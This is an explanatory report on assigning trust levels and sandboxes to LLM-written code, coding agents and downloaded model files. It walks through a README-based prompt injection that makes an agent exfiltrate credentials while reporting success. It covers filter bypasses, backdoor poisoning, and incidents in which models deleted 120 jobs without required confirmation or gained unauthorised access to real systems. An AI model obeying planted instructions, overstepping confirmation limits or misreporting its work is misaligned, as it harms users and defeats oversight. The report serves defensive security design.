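# Trust Levels and Sandboxing for Code and Files Produced by Language Models in Organisations

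## What a language model hands over, and why it starts untrusted

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing and source code. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced. A closed-weight model stays on its provider's machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone may download and run on their own hardware. Both kinds write usable programs, and many organisations now connect them to machines that run those programs immediately. In a coding agent, the model repeatedly reads files, writes code, runs commands and reads the results.

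Security staff control the use of model output with trust levels and sandboxes. A trust level is a label that fixes what an item may do, and where, until a further check raises or lowers the label. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what code running inside it can read, change or contact. The host is the machine and operating system outside the sandbox. Everything a model produces starts at the lowest trust level, untrusted, because nobody has yet established what it does, though most of it will turn out to be ordinary, useful code.

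At a hypothetical payments firm, developers use a closed-weight coding agent on their laptops. Analysts type questions in English, and an open-weight model on the firm's own servers turns them into Python programs that query the transaction records. Someone on the fraud team has also gone to a public hub where strangers publish models and downloaded a small classifier that sorts transactions into suspicious and ordinary.

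### How each kind of output turns into action

Text is usually the least dangerous kind of output. But a chat window that displays formatting will fetch an image whenever the model's answer contains an image link, and the image's address can carry parts of the conversation to whoever runs the server. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, warns about this.

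Code has no effect until something runs it, and for the analysts that happens immediately. When an analyst asks which merchants had the most refunds last week, the model writes fifteen lines of Python, and the application runs them and shows the analyst the resulting table but not the code.

When a coding agent needs a library, it issues a command to install it, and installation can run scripts that the library's publisher wrote. Language models add a risk of their own because they often suggest packages that do not exist. OWASP warns that attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them.

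A change to a configuration file can take effect later and on a different machine. If the agent edits the file that controls how the firm's build server assembles the payment software, nothing happens on the developer's laptop. The server executes the new instructions at the next build, quite possibly with passwords and deployment rights that the developer doesn't have.

Model artefacts are the files that make up or accompany a model, such as a fraud classifier. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a machine loads the file. Even without such code, a file containing the model's weights can be a risk, because anyone who alters the weights can influence every later answer.

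### Why generated code is unlike a colleague's patch

When someone at the firm writes code, automated tests run and a second developer reads it before it reaches the systems that move money. Generated code often runs within seconds, with the full rights of the person who started the tool, and somebody reads it only afterwards, if at all. According to OWASP, many developers run their agents in an auto-accept mode, in which the agent acts without waiting for approval.

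*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that developers already install software from untrusted sources several times a week. That is fair, and code from a language model differs partly in volume. But a reviewer can ask a human colleague why she did something, and the colleague knows which instructions came from her manager and which she read on a web page. A language model can't dependably tell such sources of instructions apart.

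### Causes of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse includes both malice, as when a developer asks for malware, and carelessness, as when a developer has the agent switch off an irritating check. Providers train models to refuse malicious requests, with partial success. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of requests in tests of malicious coding tasks such as building malware, up from 66.6% for its predecessor. Larger models do not necessarily refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of all the models tested, without the extra safeguards of the commercial product. Refusals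 also don't stop careless users, because their requests look harmless.

Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic includes plain mistakes in this category. Better models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected routes to a goal, which can also cause harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report released with the model) describes a mild case. During an automated audit session, the agent's instructions included a reminder that any deletion needed fresh confirmation from the user. The model generated an argument that an earlier request to clean up the batch was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

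External attackers work through the tools, files and network connections that an agent uses, or use conventional attacks on the software around the agent.

Tampered model files have no obvious place in this scheme, since Anthropic was writing about models it trains itself. An external attacker altered the fraud classifier before the firm downloaded it, but the result looks like model misbehaviour because the harm comes from the model's own answers, perhaps only when a particular trigger is present (a backdoor). The cause is the better guide to a remedy. Scanning the model's inputs will not help when the attack was complete before the file arrived, so the firm has to check where the file came from and who changed it.

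### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the placing of text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. The US standards institute NIST calls the common form agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, and names emails, websites and code repositories as channels. At the payments firm it could go like this:

1. An attacker publishes a small, working library for reading bank statements. Its README, the introductory file that comes with most software projects, contains a paragraph addressed to coding agents, in a part of the file that a person viewing the formatted page does not see.
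2. A developer asks the agent to add the library to a project. The agent downloads it and reads the README, as a sensible newcomer would.
3. The README joins the developer's request in the model's context, the running text from which the model generates its next output. Nothing in that text firmly separates the developer's instructions from material that the agent merely looked up.
4. The model treats the attacker's paragraph as part of the job and generates a command that copies a credentials file to an outside address.
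5. The agent program runs the command with the developer's rights.
6. The agent reports that it has added the library and that the tests pass.

The last step matters because users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack that leaves no trace there can succeed unnoticed, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Checking the library for malware would not have helped either, because the README contains none.

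Anthropic reports that such attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 have a success rate of roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what failed. The benchmark came from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, but the figures are Anthropic's report on its own product. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models had scored too close to the maximum for several releases to be usefully compared.

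The replacement test is harder. It grew out of a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan built the test with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers, and it contains 1,130 attacks that had worked across different models. The table compares the newer results with the older ones. Its last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one success in n attempts if each had the same independent chance p of succeeding.

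| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Arithmetic for independent attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38%; 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 | about 10% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% | Anthropic |

The first two rows come from older Gray Swan tests than the last two, so the rows do not form one series. In all of them, the measured risk rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the arithmetic predicts. This is probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over many attacks that never work and a few that work repeatedly.

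A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety. In a separate test of coding tasks, Anthropic let an automated attacker try 200 times in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, about 45 out of 8,000, but these broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With additional software that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the figures fell to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the target in such detail and risk discovery each time they try. That is true of an attacker who targets one firm, but the author of a poisoned README in a popular library gets a new attempt from every agent that reads it, with no extra effort. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand readings yield one success on average.

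Some results are better than these. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios; without them, attacks succeeded in 11. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. This is a good result for one product in its safest configuration, but the payments firm's analysts use an open-weight model, and open-weight models do much worse as a group. On Gray Swan's public tracker, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports.

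A model sometimes cannot detect a harmful instruction because it comes from the legitimate user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee pasted it into the company's coding agent. One of the steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing message.

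### The case against relying on a filter

In *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, NVIDIA's security testers argue against depending on a program to inspect an unreliable model's code and reject anything dangerous before it runs. Their evidence is a 2024 case that closely resembles the payments firm's analyst tool.

An internal NVIDIA application used PandasAI, a third-party library, to turn questions in ordinary language into Python and run the result. The library filtered the code for dangerous operations, but testers found that a crafted question could still make it run arbitrary commands on the machine, because libraries on the approved list had imported other code that the filter did not cover. An outside researcher had publicly reported a first problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, the maintainers released mitigations in July, and in November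 NVIDIA showed that they could still be bypassed. The flaw received the public identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. By then the maintainers had added an optional sandbox, the fix NVIDIA had pressed for, and a second check in which a language model judges whether code is safe. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past that check too.

A filter examines the text of a program, but the harm comes from what the program does. In a language as flexible as Python, the same action can be written in endlessly many ways, and the filter has to recognise all of them. A sandbox avoids this problem because it restricts what every program inside it can reach, however the program is written.

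One weak filter in one library does not prove that all filters fail, and in its post NVIDIA also recommends its own tools. A filter that allowed only a few harmless operations might well hold, but it would remove most of what makes generated Python useful. NVIDIA advises keeping the filter as an extra layer, because it stops careless attacks, and putting the security boundary elsewhere. Sandboxes also have flaws, and some are much stronger than others.

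### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege is the rule that a component should have only the access its task requires. OWASP gives the example of a coding agent, which doesn't need email, payment or administrative tools. Blast radius is the most damage a component could do with its access, whatever the cause.

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible harm has grown because organisations give more capable agents more access. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, limits that harm equally well whether the cause is a careless user, a confused model or a README containing malicious instructions. The organisation therefore doesn't need to predict the cause.

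The exercise is easy for the analysts' tool. If the generated Python runs under an account that can change the transaction records, one wrong line can corrupt the ledger. If it runs against a read-only copy on a machine with no outside connection, the worst likely result is a wrong table, or one that shows an analyst records she should not see. The classifier only needs to receive transactions and return scores, so it needs no internet access. The coding agent is harder because it is useful only if it can read the project, run the tests and install software. With a developer's full rights, it has what OWASP calls the same blast radius as a compromised workstation, which at a payments firm may include the keys to the live systems. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its own most confined product, which runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers with no access to the user's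 files. This keeps the possible damage to a minimum but also greatly limits the work the product can do.

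## How to assign a trust level

Least privilege alone doesn't determine how far to trust an item, because two items can need the same access but deserve different levels of trust. For example, an analyst with ten years' experience and a model that has just read a stranger's web page might each write a script to count refunds. The firm needs a procedure for assigning each item a trust level and recording it, so that anyone who finds the item later knows where it may run.

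### Four questions

The firm establishes where the item came from. For generated code, it identifies the model, its version and the person who asked for the code. For a model file, it identifies the publisher and a record of any changes since publication. If nobody can establish the origin, the firm treats the item as if a stranger had produced it.

The trust level of code or a file depends partly on what untrusted content could have influenced it, since nobody can reliably trace one line of code back to one sentence in a model's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) therefore treats a model's response as depending on everything in its context. Untrusted content also turns up in places that look internal. In the paper's banking tests, a transaction's amount and date count as trustworthy, but its subject line does not, because the sender wrote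 it. The payments firm's own transaction records contain many such subject lines.

An assessment of what the item can reach when it runs should list actions, because a list of accounts doesn't show what each account allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. One password for the code repository may allow reading files, deleting branches and rewriting the build instructions.

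The trust level depends partly on whether the firm can undo any damage the item causes. The firm can delete a sandbox or restore a source file from version control, but it can't recall customer records that have been sent outside. Even an item with read-only access may therefore do permanent damage if it can also send data out.

The answers about origin and influence determine the highest trust level the item can have. The answers about reach and reversibility show whether the environment where it would run is safe enough for an item at that level. If it isn't, the firm should restrict the environment, for example by removing a credential or replacing the live database with a copy, rather than change the item's trust level.

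### Four levels

The levels in the table combine ideas from a 1977 integrity model and two recent schemes for agents, the one in *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). No standards body has published the levels in this form.

| Level | What the item may do | Evidence that moves it up to this level | What moves it back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Display only | People and scanners may read it; nothing runs or loads it | None, since every item starts here | Does not apply |
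| 2. Closed sandbox | Run in a disposable sandbox that has no network and no secrets | A test showing that code inside cannot reach the network, the host's files or any credential | Someone gives the sandbox a connection, a secret or a second job |
| 3. Scoped access | Contact listed hosts and use credentials that cover one task and then expire | A record of everything that influenced the item, with nothing untrusted in it; a way to undo each permitted action | The item meets untrusted content or tries an action outside its list |
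| 4. Merged | Run with the application's ordinary rights | Tests, and review by someone other than the person who asked for the code | A new version, a new dependency or a reported flaw |

Before running code in the closed sandbox, the firm needs evidence only about the sandbox, because it loses little if the code is hostile. The firm needs evidence about the item itself before giving it scoped access or merging it.

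Jiang and colleagues study skills, which are packages of instructions or code that an agent loads for a recurring kind of task. They suggest that a skill with a good record over many supervised runs could be allowed to run without approval, but should lose that permission after a single safety violation. Making trust slow to gain and quick to lose is sensible, but a good record is weak evidence against a backdoor or an attacker who can wait. Popularity is even weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in one public marketplace. The most-downloaded skill there had nine vulnerabilities, and someone had raised its ranking with 4,000 fake downloads.

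The evidence for raising an item's trust level must come from outside the item. A skill's description can contain text designed to persuade an agent to load it with more rights, so the software around the agent has to decide which rights the skill gets. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) sets a stricter test for notes that an agent keeps between tasks: a note gains authority only when at least two independent parties vouch for it, through separate authenticated channels or from separate administrative domains. At the payments firm, the developer who asked for a patch and the colleague who reviews it are two parties. The agent's summary of the patch is not independent evidence, and neither are passing tests if the agent wrote them.

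### The least trusted input sets the ceiling

An output is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy thing that went into it. The idea goes back to the 1977 integrity model of Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation. Earlier military models stopped secret data from reaching people without clearance. Biba wanted to prevent sabotage by stopping corrupted data from reaching important programs, so he gave every program and file an integrity level and worked out several policies for what should happen when a program accesses a file below its own level.

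Under his strict policy, the program may not read the file. Under his low-water-mark policy, it may read anything, but reading a lower-level file reduces its level to that file's level, and afterwards it may change only files at or below the new level. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) writes this step as i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)), where s is the program, o is the file and i is the integrity level. A third policy, which Biba named after the protection rings of the Multics operating system, lets a program read anything and keep its level, and relies on the program to check what it has read.

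A coding agent with a developer's full rights works under the ring policy, even if nobody chose it. The agent keeps all its access whatever it reads, so security depends on the model detecting an attack. The low-water-mark policy suits agents better because it doesn't rely on the model to do this.

For model output the rule becomes:

level(output) ≤ min(level(model), level(input 1), …, level(input n))

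A source's trust level is the highest level the firm would allow an item on the strength of that source alone. The formula uses ≤ because the minimum is only a ceiling, and an item below it still needs the evidence in the table before it moves up. The formula includes the model as well as its inputs. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, which is a fair simplification when prompt injection is the only concern. The assumption fails for weights from an unknown source, because a tampered model can produce bad code from a clean request.

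Suppose the payments firm also maintains an open-source library, and a member of the public opens an issue (a bug report on the project's website). A developer asks the coding agent to fix the bug. The firm puts the developer and its own repository at trust level 4, and the closed-weight model at 3 because nobody has reviewed what it writes. It puts strangers at 2, since a closed sandbox is built for hostile code.

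1. The session starts with the developer's request and the repository. Its ceiling is min(3, 4, 4) = 3, so the agent may hold a short-lived credential for one branch.
2. The agent asks for the text of the issue. The ceiling becomes min(3, 4, 4, 2) = 2. The agent program must withdraw the credential and the network connection before the text enters the model's context, because the very next command might be the attacker's.
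3. The agent writes a fix and runs the tests in a closed sandbox.
4. The agent tries to push its branch, and the program refuses. The developer reads the changes and pushes them herself. Her check moves the patch up, but the session stays at 2.
5. The next task begins in a fresh session, back at 3.

The ceiling falls even if the issue is honest, as most are. Biba called this behaviour disagreeable, because a program that reads the wrong thing can lose access to files it needs until it restarts. He also considered a variant in which a file's level drops when a low-level program writes to it, but thought it unsuitable for real systems, because careless programs would bring everything down to the lowest level. An agent still needs part of that variant. If it saves notes after reading the issue and a new session opens them at level 3, the stranger's text is now trusted as the agent's own. Notes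 from a level 2 session therefore have to stay at level 2 until a person has read them.

### Information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control is a more precise alternative to restarting the session every time an agent reads something doubtful. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the data combine, and checks them before the agent acts.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted material and has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. If the plan is to fetch an issue, summarise it and save the summary as a draft, a malicious issue can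 spoil the summary but can't add a step that emails the credentials file.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data as trusted or untrusted and treats any mixture of the two as untrusted, which is the minimum rule with two levels. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the label on the session doesn't change. The planner can tell another tool to send the contents to a colleague without reading them itself. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the agent learns along the way, whereas the FIDES planner may open a variable, which lowers the label on everything that follows.

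FIDES also has an intermediate option, in which the planner can ask a quarantined model a question, such as whether an email contains a request for a meeting, and accept only a yes or no. The answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, and a policy may let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested all this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. With checks, no attacks succeeded against any agent. The agents completed fewer tasks with the checks, and the table gives the percentage that each agent completed when there were no attacks.

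| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent with checks is close to what the payments firm would get by applying the minimum rule to a whole session. The loss is severe in every setting except travel, where the policy permits many of the tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES recovers part of the loss in the other three settings. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, helped further because it handled the variables better.

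Some of the failures are correct behaviour. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. A payment ordered by a document has the same structure as an attack, and a label can't show whether the agent should follow a particular document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also tests its agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, similarly concludes that some classes of task need softer defences, and that a formal system at least forces the designer to write down each exception. A payments firm will have many such tasks, and its staff can judge them better than the software can because they know which documents to expect.

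CaMeL has done worse in later tests than its reputation suggests. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacks that CaMeL stopped while leaving the user's own task unfinished, and in 4,706 of them the agent made at most two tool calls before giving up. The model in those tests, MiniMax-M2.7, often failed to produce a program in the form that CaMeL expects. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) tested CaMeL on GPT-5 because its completion rate fell heavily with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but even on GPT-5 it finished fewer AgentDojo tasks than an agent with no defence. The paper also cites a score of zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks need steps that can't be planned in advance. Both papers propose a rival defence, so some of the gap may be due to tuning. But a firm that switches models every few months would run into the same tuning problem.

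The choice of policy matters as much as the labels. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with the same software. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs under either. What happens after a refusal also matters. In *APPA* (2026), an agent that gets a suggested remedy when a check blocks it finished 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks free of attacks in the paper's "chaos" test profile, against 35.8% to 45.0% for one FIDES set-up. Completion dropped to 35.0% in a related test without the suggested remedies, so most of the gain came from helping the agent recover after a refusal. *APPA* claims these results only for the configurations it tested, not for every possible FIDES policy.

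### Published schemes

Jiang and colleagues sort skills into four tiers. In the first, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In the second, it reads the instructions. In the third, it may act with approval or inside a sandbox, and in the fourth, it acts without asking, within preset limits and under monitoring. Unknown skills start in the first tier. The second tier is the weak point because the agent may carry out the instructions it reads unless the software locks its tools while they load. For the same reason, files at the firm's display-only level must be shown only to people, since any file an agent reads becomes one of its inputs.

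Meta's rule limits what an agent can do in one session instead of grading individual items. It covers three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems, so it avoids untrustworthy input by filtering what it reads by author. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it accesses internal systems.

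The payments firm's agent breaks Meta's rule when it reads a public issue while holding the developer's credentials. The minimum rule leads to the same conclusion and adds a remedy, which is to drop the credentials. Meta's rule is far easier to apply, since a team can check a design in a minute without labelling any data. But it gives little help with a single file or patch, and the result depends on what the team calls sensitive. An agent with no private data, but with write access to a repository that feeds the build server, looks acceptable unless the team considers what the build server does. Meta says that satisfying the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

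Autonomy ladders, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, grade how much an agent does without asking a person, which is different from trust. An agent that asks before every step ranks low on such a ladder even if it has credentials for the live ledger. A tired person could then damage the ledger by approving one wrong step.

Government guidance starts with security controls. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on control overlays for AI systems, which are sets of controls selected from its general catalogue and adapted to particular uses. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. An overlay can specify the safeguards an agent system should have, but the payments firm still has to work out for itself that the agent's patch and the fraud classifier belong at different trust levels.

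### Calling everything untrusted

A security officer could reasonably find all this excessive and prefer to treat all model output as untrusted, run it in a sandbox, and have a person approve whatever leaves. That rule avoids labelling errors, which do happen and which matter because FIDES stops attacks only if the data carry the right labels. *SPA* (2026) similarly criticises systems with elaborate rules because their guarantees depend on whether somebody wrote the policy for each tool correctly and completely.

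The officer is right about the analysts' tool. Its code never needs to leave a closed sandbox, so finer distinctions between trust levels would change nothing, and a firm with no other use for language models could do without them.

The rule becomes burdensome once an agent works outside the sandbox, because a person then has to make every decision. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that requested approval before every consequential action finished 24.3%. The same agent with labels, requesting approval only when an action failed the policy, finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, which is given the labels and the policy and can plan around them, finished 59.1%. Across all the tasks the agents finished, the number of approvals fell from 48.2 for the agent that always requested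 approval to 18.8 for FIDES.

The experiment assumes that people approve every harmless action and stop every harmful one. This makes the agent that asks for approval most often look better than it would in practice, since people who see many prompts stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues also let a person vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the person reads one email and the agent does all ten. This is efficient but relies heavily on one reading, and a stranger's email can hide a line that the reader skims past.

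The blanket rule also doesn't cover the stranger's issue and the downloaded classifier, the two things most likely to carry an attack into the firm, because they are not model output. It also provides no way for output to leave the sandbox. A patch that a colleague has reviewed and merged was once model output, so the firm needs at least one more level unless the patch is to stay in the sandbox forever. The officer's rule is still the right starting point, and the firm can add the other levels when its first agent needs a credential.

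### The payments firm's three uses

The first written classification has six rows, because the coding agent produces several kinds of item.

| Item | Origin and influences | Reach, and whether the firm can undo the damage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' generated Python | The firm's copy of an open-weight model; the analyst's question; possibly subject lines that strangers typed | A read-only extract of the records; the firm deletes the sandbox after each run | Closed sandbox |
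| Coding agent, ordinary session | A provider's closed-weight model; the developer; the firm's repository | One branch and one package host; version control undoes changes | Scoped access |
| The same session after a public issue | As above, with a stranger's text | Project files and tests | Closed sandbox |
| The agent's change to build settings | Whatever the session has read | The build server's passwords and deployment rights; some effects are permanent | Display only until review |
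| The agent's patch after tests and review | As above, with a colleague's judgement | Live payments; the firm can withdraw the patch but perhaps not the payments | Merged |
| Fraud classifier file | A stranger on a public hub; unknown training data | Transactions in, scores out | Display only until checks, then closed sandbox |

The analysts' code has to work on transaction records, but it can't query them from a closed sandbox, which has no network access. The application can copy the records it needs into the sandbox before the code starts. These records contain customers' data, but the code can send that data only to the result table. The application should display the table as plain text so that image links can't leak data.

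If the coding agent's package host is the public registry, the first library the agent installs brings a stranger's code and README into the session, and the ceiling falls to 2 before the agent starts work. Scoped access is practical only if the host is a private mirror of packages the firm has already vetted.

Isolating the classifier in a sandbox doesn't prevent wrong answers, which are the main risk. FIDES can let an agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted source because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, but one bit is enough for a fraud classifier to do harm. Someone who tampered with the file before the firm downloaded it needs only one wrong "ordinary" to get a fraudulent payment through. Under the minimum rule, the score has the same trust level as the file, so the firm can use it to send more transactions to the fraud team, but a low score shouldn't exempt any transaction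 from the firm's existing checks.

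## What can be checked about open-weight and closed-weight models

The minimum rule requires a trust level for the model as well as for its inputs, so the payments firm has to decide how much it knows about the coding agent's closed-weight model and the analysts' open-weight one. It can check different things about each, but it cannot establish that either has no backdoor.

### Five questions about any model

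| Question | Closed-weight model, run by its provider | Open-weight model on the firm's machines | Open-weight model on a hosting company's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm fix the version? | It can ask for a version by name | Yes, by hashing the files | It can ask for a version by name |
| Who receives the prompts? | The provider | The firm | The host |
| Who can change the model without notice? | The provider | The firm's own administrators | The host |
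| Who answers for a fault? | The provider, as far as the contract says | The firm | The host for the service, often nobody for the weights |
| How can the firm audit behaviour? | By sending prompts | By sending prompts and by measuring what happens inside the model | By sending prompts |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so the firm can record the hashes when it tests the open-weight model and compare them whenever a server loads it. It should hash the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that the model reads), the chat template (which arranges a conversation into one text) and any adapters (small add-on weight files), since each can change the answers. A matching hash shows only that these are the files the firm tested, and they may have been bad from the start.

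A customer of a closed-weight model has no files to hash, and the provider may change the instructions or filters around the model without changing the version name. The customer can watch for such changes by running the same test tasks every week, several times each because answers vary by chance, and comparing the pass rates. The tests would show if the model had become generally worse at writing safe code, but they wouldn't expose a trigger that none of the tasks contains.

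The provider also receives everything that enters the model's context. For a coding agent, this includes the developer's question, the source files the agent opens, the output of failed tests and any customer records in the logs it reads. The contract should therefore state how long the provider keeps this material, whether it trains on it, which staff may read it and in which country it is stored.

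Open weights keep an organisation's data on its own systems only if it downloads them and runs the model itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes, reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and that its weights were due by 27 July. Anyone who used the model before the weights came out was in the same position as a customer of a closed-weight model. Permissive licences such as MIT provide no warranty, so a firm that runs open weights under one has to find and fix faults itself.

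### How few documents implant a backdoor

An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public hub, which threatens people who download models. An attacker can also plant poisoned pages on the web that a developer may later train on, which threatens closed-weight models as well. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents such an attack takes. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

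The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

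The poison worked equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest were trained on over twenty times more clean text. Most people would expect the extra text to dilute it. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, gave the same pattern. The team taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. They repeated the experiment on the closed-weight GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A customer can therefore put a backdoor into its own version of a closed-weight model by training it on unchecked examples.

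The planted behaviours were simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that commercial models receive later, and in one experiment further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into payment code might need many more documents. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate for the payments firm's models, but the experiment undermines the argument that a provider's training set is too big to poison.

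### Why the weights don't reveal a backdoor

Weights contain no list of rules that an inspector could read. The numbers that implement a backdoor also help produce ordinary answers, so inspectors usually search for an input that sets the backdoor off. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens reads as four tokens. Testing all of the roughly six billion billion possible four-token phrases at a million a second would take some 185,000 years, and the inspector doesn't know that the trigger has four tokens.

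*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning itself. A firm that tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on its own data has to test it again.

Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that an attacker who directly sets the weights of certain kinds of neural network can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, even by someone who has every weight. For attackers who only poison training data, Khilar cites an argument that they could not hide a backdoor this well, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples and could not learn one too obscure for an inspector to reconstruct.

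A provider can check a model more thoroughly than its customers can, since it has the weights and the training data. It still faces the same search problem, so it can honestly assure customers only that its tests found nothing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme about backdoors, and concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and pre-trained models that go into a modern system. It also reports that models pick up exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, so even a provider with perfectly clean data couldn't promise that no hidden trigger exists. Nobody yet knows how to remove a discovered backdoor without harming the model, and a defender who tries can't be sure that the backdoor is gone.

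### Detection and false-alarm rates

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

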